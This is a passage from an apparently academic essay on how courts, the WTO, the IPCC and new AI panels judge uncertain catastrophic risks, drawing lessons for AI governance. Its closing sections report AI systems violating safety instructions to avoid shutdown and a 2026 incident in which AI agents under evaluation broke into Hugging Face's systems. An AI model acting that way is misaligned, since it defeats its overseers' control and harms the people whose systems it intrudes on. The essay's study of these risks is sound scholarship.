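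A second argument greatly reduces the estimated risk if it is independent of the first. In the example, two independent arguments that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would both fail only once in a million cases, and the total risk would fall back to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise the layered treatment of black holes for this reason. But Kent and Calogero warn against assuming independence, because the cosmic-ray calculations also rely on theories about how particles behave.

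A weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they call it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They also say that nobody has much idea what the value is. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the thing dangerous, and most failed safety arguments concern things that are safe anyway. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil by saying that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to disaster. Many physicists would say much the same about strangelets. The formula therefore shows that an estimate of one in a billion is too certain, but not how high the risk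 is.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. The Scientific Policy Committee's claim of a "proof" excluding any possibility of danger has the same fault, since it too depends on an argument.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) contrasts these cases with AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". The formula still matters for AI, and it matters more to people with low estimates. Suppose the developer who puts the risk at 0.05 per cent allows a 10 per cent chance that her reasoning is flawed, in which case the panel's 5 per cent would be right. Her overall figure becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.55 per cent, which is about eleven times her original estimate. If the panel makes the same allowance for her, its figure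 falls only from 5 to about 4.5 per cent. Even if she puts the chance of a flaw at only 1 per cent, her figure roughly doubles.

The LHC has since run for years without a disaster. This is strong evidence that a disaster was never likely, but it isn't enough to determine whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

### What the courts decided

In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC, naming CERN and several US government bodies that had helped pay for the LHC. According to Tan, an editor at an American law review, the government argued that Sancho had alleged no injury particular to him, since the machine would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. It also argued that CERN ran the LHC and the US government had no significant part in it, and that Sancho had sued too late because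 any duty of oversight had arisen in 1997 or 1998.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii granted the government's motion to dismiss. She found that American courts had no jurisdiction over the machine, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. Wagner appealed. A group of nuclear physicists, including two Nobel laureates, filed a brief against him through the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009). They argued that his claim was speculative and that withdrawing U.S. funds wouldn't stop the project, since the United States supplied only 10 per cent of the total.

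The appeal court dismissed the case in August 2010. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the court found that Wagner had failed to show a "credible threat of harm" and so lacked standing (the right to bring a claim), and that the US government did not control the LHC.

These are ordinary legal reasons, and the court was probably right that an order against American agencies would have achieved little. But the government's argument about injury oddly implies that nobody could sue over a danger to everyone on Earth, even though residents could sue over a danger to their own neighbourhood. Calogero had worried about the political version of this problem, since American institutions would decide on RHIC and most of the people it supposedly endangered had no vote in the United States.

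The courts did not examine the reviews themselves either. In the cattlemen's case, the judges asked whether the wildlife agency had dealt properly with the challenge to its finding. The courts dismissed Wagner's suit because he had brought it to the wrong place, or at least hadn't shown enough to be heard. The dismissal gave him no reason to think that anyone neutral had checked how the physicists reached their answer.

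### Judging the assessors instead of the physics

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the American lawyer Eric Johnson imagines a judge who has to rule on a request for a preliminary injunction, an order halting an activity while a lawsuit continues. The alleged harm is the end of the world, and the judge can't follow the physics. She could call experts, but nearly all of them belong to the field whose work is in question. "Help is everywhere, but trustworthiness is in short supply," he writes. He proposes that she examine the people who made the assessment and their incentives, which courts know how to do. Cartlidge (2010) reports in *Law and the end of the world* that Johnson believes courts must step in if required.

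A judge could learn a lot this way from the record of the collider reviews. She could see that CERN's management chose the 2008 panel, that four of its five members worked for CERN, and that one of them had co-written the paper on which the panel mainly relied. She could see that CERN published the review a few months before the collider started, and that nobody had the job of arguing the other side. She could read how Brookhaven's reviewers responded to a serious error and what Brookhaven did afterwards, and she could compare the wording of the conclusions. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger", and the Scientific Policy Committee wrote of a proof, though the confidence of all three rests largely on the same calculation.

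Outsiders can check even some of the numbers. In 2015 Kent corrected a figure he had miscopied by a factor of two, and thanked Eric Johnson for questioning it.

A critic who thinks the collider is dangerous could accept these questions without giving up her view, because a judge would ask the same questions of a panel that had reported a danger. The physicists had reason to accept them too. Calogero noticed that some colleagues who dismissed his questions about colliders with jokes insisted on outside oversight of biologists who manipulate genes, so they already accepted the principle but did not apply it to themselves.

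But good incentives don't make a panel competent. A judge might find that a panel was impartial but understood nothing, or that it had conflicts of interest but was right, and CERN's reviewers were very probably right. Scrutiny of motives is therefore only part of the case that Estlund requires. The rest has to come from things like open publication and replies to critics. The collider reviews do fairly well on this, since people outside the panels found several flaws and the physicists fixed or conceded most of them. Those flaws are also evidence that P(not A) was not tiny.

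If a judge found that the 2008 panel was too close to CERN, that would not show that the LHC was dangerous. Stopping the collider indefinitely would treat a fault in the procedure as a finding about the physics. She could instead order a second assessment with a red team and a deadline, which would cost little compared with the machine. Similar doubts about who employs the experts arise in trade disputes, such as the one over beef hormones, and wherever AI developers assess their own models.

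Kent and Calogero show that a person can fault the process without rejecting the verdict. Epistemic proceduralism needs an example of the reverse, someone in the jailer's position who rejects the verdict but accepts the process. Wagner is the obvious candidate, but he never had the chance to take that position because no court got as far as considering whether the process was sound.

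## The beef hormone dispute at the World Trade Organization

The dispute over hormone-treated beef is much more like the jailer's case than Wagner's lawsuit was. Europe lost before a tribunal whose jurisdiction it had accepted, still believed it was right, and later went back to the same tribunal.

Many North American farmers give beef cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Communities (EC), the European Union's name in trade law at the time, began to restrict the practice in 1981. In 1988 it banned the use of hormones for growth, along with imports of meat from treated cattle, because of fears that residues in the meat could cause cancer. The rules covered three natural hormones (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). The United States and Canada considered the meat safe and in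 1996 challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

At the WTO, a three-person panel hears a case first, and the parties can appeal on points of law to a standing court, the Appellate Body. The panel found against Europe in August 1997. The Appellate Body's decision, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), upheld that result but rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

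### What the treaty requires

The dispute was about the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, which limits how WTO members may restrict trade to protect food safety and animal and plant health. Four of its provisions matter here:

- Article 3 tells members to base their rules on international standards where these exist, but a member may choose a higher level of protection if it meets the agreement's other conditions.
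- Article 5.1 requires members to base their rules on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances".
- Article 5.5 forbids arbitrary differences between the levels of protection a member chooses in different situations, if they result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- Article 5.7 lets a member adopt a provisional rule when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided it seeks more information and reviews the rule within a reasonable time.

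*Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* lists some of the many questions the treaty leaves open, including whether minority opinions count, what standard they must meet, and how closely a rule must follow from the assessment. The Appellate Body had to settle these questions.

### Europe's right to its own threshold

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had adopted standards for five of the six hormones on the advice of JECFA, a scientific committee run jointly by the UN's food and health agencies. The panel read Article 3 as requiring governments to conform to these standards, and treated higher protection as an exception that Europe had to justify.

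The Appellate Body disagreed because Codex standards are recommendations, and the panel's reading would have made them binding. It would not lightly assume that sovereign states had meant to take on the heavier obligation. It called a member's power to choose its own level of protection an "autonomous right", and said that the complaining countries must establish a case before Europe had to answer it. It found that the United States and Canada had done so.

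Europe also did not have to show that the danger was large. The treaty defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential" for harm, and the judges took this to mean a possibility, with no minimum probability. They excluded only the theoretical doubt that remains because science can never prove that a substance will harm nobody. The panel had left out the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones, treating it as a matter for politicians managing the risk. The Appellate Body disagreed because the treaty makes no such distinction. It held that an assessment could cover more than laboratory results, since the relevant risk is the one "in the real world where people live and work and die". By the same reasoning, an assessment of an AI model could include the chance that users get round the safeguards or that the developer ignores its own rules.

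The ruling on minority scientific opinion matters most for AI because it allows a government to act on a serious danger before experts agree. The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion or adopt the majority view. Most governments follow mainstream opinion, but "equally responsible and representative governments may act in good faith" on a divergent view from qualified and respected scientists. The judges thought this especially reasonable when the danger threatens life.

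### Why the ban still failed

Europe lost because the science it submitted didn't support the ban. Most of the studies concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer showed that hormones can cause cancer, but they didn't examine residues in the meat of treated cattle. The judges found the monographs relevant but not specific enough.

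The best evidence for Europe came from Dr Lucier, one of the panel's expert advisers. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogen as prescribed. The Appellate Body calculated that, if he was right, such meat would give up to 371 people in the European Union cancer. That figure is too high because his estimate covered only women and the judges applied it to the whole population of 371 million, but even half of it would be a lot of people. They set the estimate aside because he hadn't based it on studies of residues in meat, and his opinion alone could not outweigh studies that had examined them. So a minority view can support a rule, but its holder needs to have investigated the specific risk in dispute.

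Europe also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The judges agreed that this risk was relevant but found that Europe had not assessed it. The closest thing to an assessment was one conference paper that set out a framework for studying the problem.

The panel inferred that the ban was really meant to protect European beef producers, because Europe tolerated no residues of these hormones but set no limit on residues of carbadox, a drug that makes piglets grow faster. The Appellate Body agreed that Europe couldn't justify the difference. But it found no disguised protectionism, because European farmers were under the same ban and consumers were sincerely worried after scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs. Such comparisons would be useful for AI as well, because a government that forbids one tiny risk from AI and accepts a much larger one of the same kind owes people an explanation.

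### Whether good reasons exist and whether anyone used them

Europe had asked the WTO to check only whether European authorities had followed the required procedure. The Appellate Body refused. It said that panels should make an "objective assessment of the facts" without deferring completely to a government's investigation. It also said that panels should not repeat the investigation, because they are poorly suited to do so.

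The Appellate Body also rejected a procedural test that the panel had invented, which required evidence that European institutions had actually considered the studies when they adopted the ban or later. It held that "based on" describes an objective relationship between a rule and an assessment, regardless of what officials had in mind. A government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation. On this reading, it could also adopt a rule before looking for the science to support it.

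This differs from a jury trial, where a conviction doesn't stand merely because someone could later put together a good case against the defendant. The jury must have heard the case, and Estlund's argument depends on that. Under the 1998 ruling, a badly made decision can pass if an adequate justification is available. That would be little comfort to someone who suspects that an AI panel's designers had the answer in mind. An advantage is that outsiders can apply the test to published documents without proving what officials were thinking.

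The Appellate Body was also lenient towards the panel's own mistakes. It found that the panel had misquoted Dr Lucier and inaccurately represented its experts' views on how easily farmers could abuse the hormones. It still let the panel's work stand, because only a deliberate or grossly negligent distortion of the evidence would have shown a failure to assess the facts objectively. Estlund's account of authority similarly allows for modest errors.

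### A second assessment and a second case

Europe kept the ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate with duties on up to $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada on up to C$11.3 million. Europe meanwhile commissioned new research and obtained new opinions from its scientific advisers. In 2003 it adopted a revised directive that banned oestradiol-17β permanently and, citing Article 5.7, banned the other five hormones provisionally. It argued that JECFA had relied on outdated data and used a method unsuitable for hormones, since tiny differences in exposure might have dramatic effects.

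According to the WTO's summary of the second case, Europe complained in November 2004 that the United States should have ended its retaliation because Europe had removed the measures the WTO had condemned. The panel ruled that Europe's new directive still broke the SPS Agreement. In October 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body overturned that finding in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008).

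One ground was that the panel had exceeded its role. A commentary from the same month, *Is the bloodbath in Hormones justified?* (2008), describes the error as doing its own risk assessment instead of reviewing Europe's. The panel had in effect surveyed its expert advisers and sided with the opinions it found most convincing. The Appellate Body said a panel should review an assessment without deciding whether it is correct. The panel should ask whether the science comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as reputable, whether the reasoning from it is objective and coherent, and whether the results sufficiently support the rule. A panel can therefore uphold a rule even if all its own advisers would have reached a different conclusion.

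The Appellate Body also relaxed the conditions for provisional rules. The panel had presumed that if an international standard exists, there must be enough evidence for a full assessment, and that only a "critical mass" of new evidence could change this. The Appellate Body thought this too strict, because new evidence from a respected source could make the older evidence insufficient without overturning everything scientists had believed. This matters for a field like AI, where an assessment that was adequate two years ago may be of little use for judging current systems.

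### The experts who had already given their answer

The other ground concerned two of the six scientists who advised the panel, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had served for years on JECFA, the committee whose work Europe was attacking. When JECFA re-evaluated the three natural hormones in 1999, Boisseau chaired the committee and Boobis was one of two people who drafted its report. The panel sent its advisers 62 written questions. Boisseau answered 59 and Boobis 45, while none of the others answered more than 31.

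The panel defended its choice by saying it needed people who knew JECFA's work from the inside. It also argued that JECFA's reports weren't these two men's personal work, because JECFA decides by consensus, and that scientists are used to reviewing research that contradicts their own.

The Appellate Body accepted none of this. It didn't question the two men's qualifications, and it expected experts to hold strong views. But the panel had asked them to do more than explain JECFA's work. It had also asked whether Europe's assessment showed a danger, and that assessment rested on the claim that JECFA was wrong. Anyone in that position would naturally favour his own earlier work, and Boisseau did measure Europe's findings against JECFA's limits. The consensus behind JECFA's work didn't remove the problem, because people who join a consensus tend to identify with it. The Appellate Body therefore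 found in its 2008 report that the consultation breached due process, the guarantee that a tribunal treats both sides fairly and impartially.

The judges were less concerned about Boobis's funding. Europe had objected that he received money from pharmaceutical companies, but the objection failed because Europe hadn't shown that those companies had any connection with firms that made the hormones. This seems right on the evidence, though it means that a party with little ability to investigate an expert's finances will struggle to prove a conflict of interest.

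Europe objected to the two men in January 2006, before the panel had the experts' answers, so the objection didn't depend on the result. The principle would also bar the scientists who wrote Europe's own assessment from advising the panel, so it doesn't favour either side's view of hormones.

Excluding people who worked on the assessments at issue makes experts harder to find. Only six of the available candidates had extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party objected to each of them. Canada warned that excluding JECFA's members would greatly shrink the pool. In AI the problem would probably be worse, because the people who best understand an evaluation of a new model are often those who designed the evaluation. A tribunal could partly avoid this by letting the people who wrote an assessment explain and defend it as witnesses, while others advise on whether it is sound.

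### A settlement without a verdict

After throwing out the panel's findings, the Appellate Body said it couldn't complete the analysis itself. It left open whether the 2003 ban was lawful, left the retaliation in place, and recommended that the parties start new proceedings to settle whether Europe had complied. They negotiated instead, and in May 2009 Europe agreed to open a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle that had not received growth hormones, while the United States agreed to scale back its duties in stages. Canada reached a similar agreement in 2011. The ban remained in force, and no tribunal ever decided whether the 2003 assessment was good enough.

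Europe never accepted that the meat was safe, and the WTO never required it to. But Europe did accept the process to a considerable extent. The European Commission called the 1998 report a valuable contribution, although Europe had lost the case. Europe also did the further research and, when it thought it had met its obligations, returned to the WTO to say so.

Estlund's jailer carries out the verdict, but Europe kept its ban on the beef after the WTO ruled against it. Europe's defenders can say that the 1998 ruling condemned a ban without a supporting assessment, so producing an assessment was a proper way to comply. Its critics can answer that Europe decided to keep the ban first and then looked for evidence to justify it. Both descriptions fit what happened. In Estlund's terms, the WTO's permission to impose a cost on Europe worked reasonably well, but it's much less clear that the ruling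 created a duty Europe felt bound to obey. Europe put up with retaliatory tariffs for about ten years, and a government that cares enough about a rule may treat such tariffs as the price of keeping it.

### What the model would mean for AI

If states agreed to apply the same principle to AI, each could decide how much danger it would accept, but it would have to support any restriction with a reasoned assessment. A developer or another state could challenge the reasoning before a tribunal, which would not have to decide how likely a catastrophe is. This would partly solve Kappel's problem, because the two sides would have to agree only on what counts as respectable evidence and coherent reasoning.

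This works because the procedure has to meet a much lower standard than the one Estlund sets for a jury. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament disagreed widely even among themselves. If experts at both ends of that range count as qualified and respected, one government could ban a type of AI system while its neighbour permitted it, and both could give defensible reasons. Review of this kind has some epistemic value because it would remove rules that have no serious support, but it doesn't help anyone find out which government is right.

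It could also remove rules that have good reasons behind them. Much of the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI consists of general arguments about very capable systems. The cancer monographs were general in the same way, and a developer could object that the arguments about AI don't address her model. Article 5.7 is a better fit, since it would allow a temporary restriction while the government looked for evidence about particular systems, but it would be hard to know when to end the restriction. Europe's provisional ban outlasted the litigation, and a provisional rule on AI could also last a very long time if decisive evidence is as scarce as the forecasters' search for cruxes suggests.

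The model is also one-sided. Under the SPS Agreement a government must justify its restrictions, but nobody can use Article 5.1 to demand an assessment from a government that leaves a danger unregulated. This favours inaction, for the reason Lister gave about defaults. This bias may be tolerable for food, because a country that accepts hormone-treated beef mostly exposes its own consumers, and a stricter country can stop the meat at the border. But border controls would not protect a country from a catastrophe caused by an AI system trained abroad. If every state keeps its own threshold, the least cautious state able to build such systems sets the level of danger for everyone else.

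Another complaint is that a duty to produce science favours those who can pay for it. The treaty partly addresses this. Poorer members could delay applying the treaty, by five years for the least developed and two for other developing countries, and any member may rely on someone else's assessment. But a government that borrows an assessment also takes on its conclusions, and the bodies that produce assessments may not share that government's worries. Litigation is expensive as well. According to *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, a chronology from the US trade representative's office, the panel in the second case postponed its expected report from October 2006 to June 2007, partly because the science was so complex. It reported in March 2008.

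The United States and Canada said that they had assessed and approved the hormone MGA, but they refused to hand over the studies because the data were proprietary and confidential. This left Europe with almost no evidence on MGA. The Appellate Body noted the refusal but still held that Europe had no risk assessment to support its ban on the hormone. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own unreleased models. If a regulator had to prove its case without that evidence, a company could defeat a rule by withholding it. An AI version of the procedure would need to compel disclosure or allow the tribunal to assume that withheld results are unfavourable.

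Companies can also influence the standards used to judge an assessment. Claudia Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, warns of "epistemic capture" in the technical standards for the European Union's AI Act, where industry's priorities could become requirements that look objective. The 1998 ruling is a partial defence, because it stops an international standard from binding a government that wants more protection. It wouldn't help a government that lacked the expertise to explain why the standard was too weak.

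The WTO's members had consented to its procedures by signing the treaty. The Appellate Body relied on that consent when it described a balance between the powers that members had ceded to the WTO and those they had kept. The case therefore can't show that a sound procedure binds states that never agreed to it. Binding those states would require something like normative consent. Even actual consent lasts only as long as the parties keep the institution running. The United States, which had won in 1998, later blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body over wider complaints about its rulings, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear an appeal. An AI developer has usually signed no agreement, and if she is bound, it is through the state that made the rule.

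## Scientific panels on climate and on AI

The WTO's judges reviewed assessments that each government had made or borrowed for itself, whereas on climate change governments share one assessor. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to summarise what researchers know about the climate. Its members are states. Under its *Principles and Procedures*, any country in the UN or the WMO can join, and the members make all major decisions together. The IPCC delivers a verdict but makes no rules, and governments decide elsewhere how to respond.

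### How a climate report gets written

The member governments first agree on an outline. They and observer organisations then nominate experts. The governments also elect a bureau of scientists, which picks the authors from the nominees and other researchers in the field. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and a mix of newcomers and veterans. For the 2013 volume on physical science, Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and over 600 contributing authors, from dozens of countries.

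An older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* sets out three reviews. Experts comment first, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then comment together, and finally governments alone comment on the summary. According to the IPCC (2024), each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no active part in drafting. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, the editors must also make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies. The IPCC publishes the earlier drafts and the reviewers' comments with each report, so anyone can look up an objection and see whether the authors changed anything.

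Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Every delegation has to agree to every sentence, and the authors are present to reject wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments only "accept" the chapters, meaning that they regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line (IPCC, 2018). Afterwards, the authors may change the chapters only to make minor editorial corrections or to bring them into line with the summary. Negotiations between governments can therefore lead to changes in the chapters scientists wrote, though the IPCC lists these changes in writing.

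### Words for probabilities

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales, which the IPCC revised in 2010. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where the evidence supports a probability, the authors use fixed terms for it:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
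| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These terms suit a question like whether human activity has warmed the planet, where the answer lies near the top of the scale, but they would be nearly useless for the dispute about AI. A panel that puts the risk at 5 per cent and a developer who puts it at 0.05 per cent could both choose "very unlikely", as could the median expert and the median superforecaster in the extinction tournament. A body using this scale could therefore report that people agree completely when they would support opposite rules.

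The IPCC has had a similar difficulty with ice sheets. Its 2021 report, in wording that governments approved, stated that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The report gave this low confidence because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets break up. The statement describes a danger far outside the likely range without putting a probability on it. A coastal planner can use it because she has to choose some height for a sea wall anyway. A similar statement about AI would be much less useful to a regulator deciding whether to stop a training run, because hardly any disaster can be ruled out.

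### The glacier error and the review of 2010

In its 2007 report, the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from an environmental group's report, and reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council did not assess the panel's scientific conclusions, according to PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010).

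The InterAcademy Council published its report, *Climate change assessments*, in August 2010. The reviewers thought the process had been a success overall but wanted stronger management and more transparency, according to Princeton University's *Assessment Report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (2010). The council proposed an executive committee that could act on the IPCC's behalf. The news digest *Panel of InterAcademy Council Lists Seven Key Recommendations for Changes* (2010) notes that the main recommendations also covered how IPCC authors describe uncertainty. Some had claimed high confidence in statements with little evidence, and the council wanted authors to explain how they had arrived at each rating.

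Governments adopted many of the proposals. At a session in Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) made decisions about the transparency of its reviews and how it runs its approval sessions. The IPCC (2013) lists four rounds of amendments to its main procedures between 2011 and 2013. The rules now include a protocol for handling possible errors, and the IPCC also has a policy on conflicts of interest.

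People could ask whether the IPCC's authors had taken the reviewers' comments on glaciers seriously, whatever they believed about global warming, and the InterAcademy Council could answer without taking a side on warming. Walter Wagner never got such a hearing for his complaints about the collider. But the council was not fully independent, because it belongs to the world's science academies and the IPCC's own chair had helped commission its work. CERN's reviewers were not fully independent either.

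### What government approval buys and costs

The IPCC's line-by-line approval is a little like Estlund's acceptability requirement, since a single objection can block a sentence. But Estlund gives no weight to objections that come from a vicious outlook, whereas an IPCC delegation doesn't need a respectable reason to object. Oil-producing countries have opposed references to "fossil fuels" to draw attention away from the main cause of warming. Delegations have also resisted mentions of national emissions pledges because of unresolved disagreements in the treaty negotiations. These disputes begin when governments approve the outline and often recur in later meetings.

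The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained publicly that delegates had deleted about three quarters of his section of the summary. By his account, they would agree only to text that made none of them uncomfortable. The full chapter still contained the material, but far fewer people read the chapters.

Authors in these sessions can block false sentences but can't stop governments from removing true ones. A statement that survives has therefore been examined by people with a strong motive to find fault with it, but a statement may be left out for any reason. If an AI panel used the same procedure, a state that is home to the leading developers could remove whatever reflected badly on their models.

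In return, the summary gains a political standing that scientists alone could not give it. Delegates who have argued over every sentence know what it means, and their governments can't easily claim in treaty talks that it misrepresents the science. The trade is probably worthwhile on climate, because the evidence for the central findings is strong enough to keep them in the summary despite the deletions. With AI catastrophe, the central finding is the disputed one, and governments would be tempted to delete it first.

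### Governments that approved the findings and then resisted them

Taking part in the IPCC hasn't stopped governments from rejecting its findings. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming, though the American delegation said its acceptance did not imply endorsement of the findings. At the UN climate conference in Katowice two months later, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would agree only to take note of it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion". In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

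The four governments broke no promise in Katowice, because approving an IPCC report does not commit a government to act on it. Estlund's jailer carries out a verdict he disagrees with, whereas these governments had agreed to the report's wording and then refused to treat it as a reason to do anything, and the approval procedure gave no one grounds for saying that they must.

The IPCC's work has acquired legal force only where another body with authority adopted it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires countries to count their greenhouse gas emissions by methods that the IPCC has accepted and the treaty's members have agreed on. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court took the figure from the bottom of a range that the IPCC had published for developed countries. The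 government did not dispute the science but denied that the range was binding. The judges based the duty to cut emissions on the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Netherlands had signed, and used the IPCC's work to decide how large the cut had to be.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments set up the first comparable exercise for AI in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, is the second full edition of the resulting report. More than 100 experts contributed, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel.

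The governments that advise on the International AI Safety Report don't approve it line by line, and the experts had full discretion over the content. The British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The institute also tests AI models, so it both supports the writers and produces some of the evidence in their field. The writers make no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*.

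The writers describe disagreement in the text. In the first edition, of January 2025, they wrote that expert opinion on losing control of AI varied greatly, with some experts considering it implausible and others likely. They reported no median and took no vote. In the second edition they described several plausible paths to 2030, in which AI progress slows, continues at its present pace or speeds up dramatically. They judged that evidence for several risks had grown substantially and that risk management methods were improving but still insufficient. They also marked some questions as open. For example, there is not yet enough data to tell whether AI has helped cyberattackers or defenders more, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

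This seems an honest way to report a divided field, and people at either end of the range can recognise their own views in it. But a regulator who needs a figure for a threshold won't find one. She would have to choose between the camps herself, as she would with the tournament's two medians.

Britain, China and the EU were among the backers of the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. The basic method was the same, but the US government had changed a year earlier. The American reversal illustrates Estlund's reply to Copp that a justification meant to last has to survive people changing their minds.

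### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Assembly's record shows that it adopted the resolution without a vote, and the EU's speaker praised the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

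The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. People who work for AI companies may serve, and one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind.

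The Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call and proposed the list of members. More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies reviewed them, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Some 70 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Two of the 40 experts are American, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

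Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who he said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. Both comments concerned procedure and came before the panel had written anything, so neither could be a reaction to its findings.

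At the IPCC, scientists choose the authors and governments approve the summary. Governments approve the members of the UN's AI panel, who then control the text. This arrangement avoids the deletions that annoyed Stavins, but it leaves governments freer to disown the findings. The IPCC also has outside reviewers and review editors, which the UN resolution doesn't require for the AI panel. The AI panel's members must take part in drafting and reviewing, and they may consult outside experts informally.

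The members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their appointment. In the disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the content as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It also says that the members are in "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The disclaimer doesn't identify who disagreed about what. Estlund's jury doesn't have to explain itself either, but it gives only a verdict, whereas readers of the panel's report have to guess which findings divided the members.

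### A finding that both sides can accept

The preliminary report does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The members write that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate instructions. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

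The developer who puts the risk at 0.05 per cent and the person who puts it at 5 per cent can both accept this, since neither claims to have a guarantee. Qualified people on both sides can endorse the panel's statement because it doesn't choose between them. If a state halted training solely because there was no guarantee, critics could reply, as the WTO's judges did in the beef hormone case, that such doubt never goes away and can't support a ban.

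The panel has evidence beyond the lack of a guarantee, most of it in its first thematic brief. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026) summarises the assessment that the panel published on 21 September. The assessment defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's view, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel separated its findings about the incident from its discussion of what more capable agents might do. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

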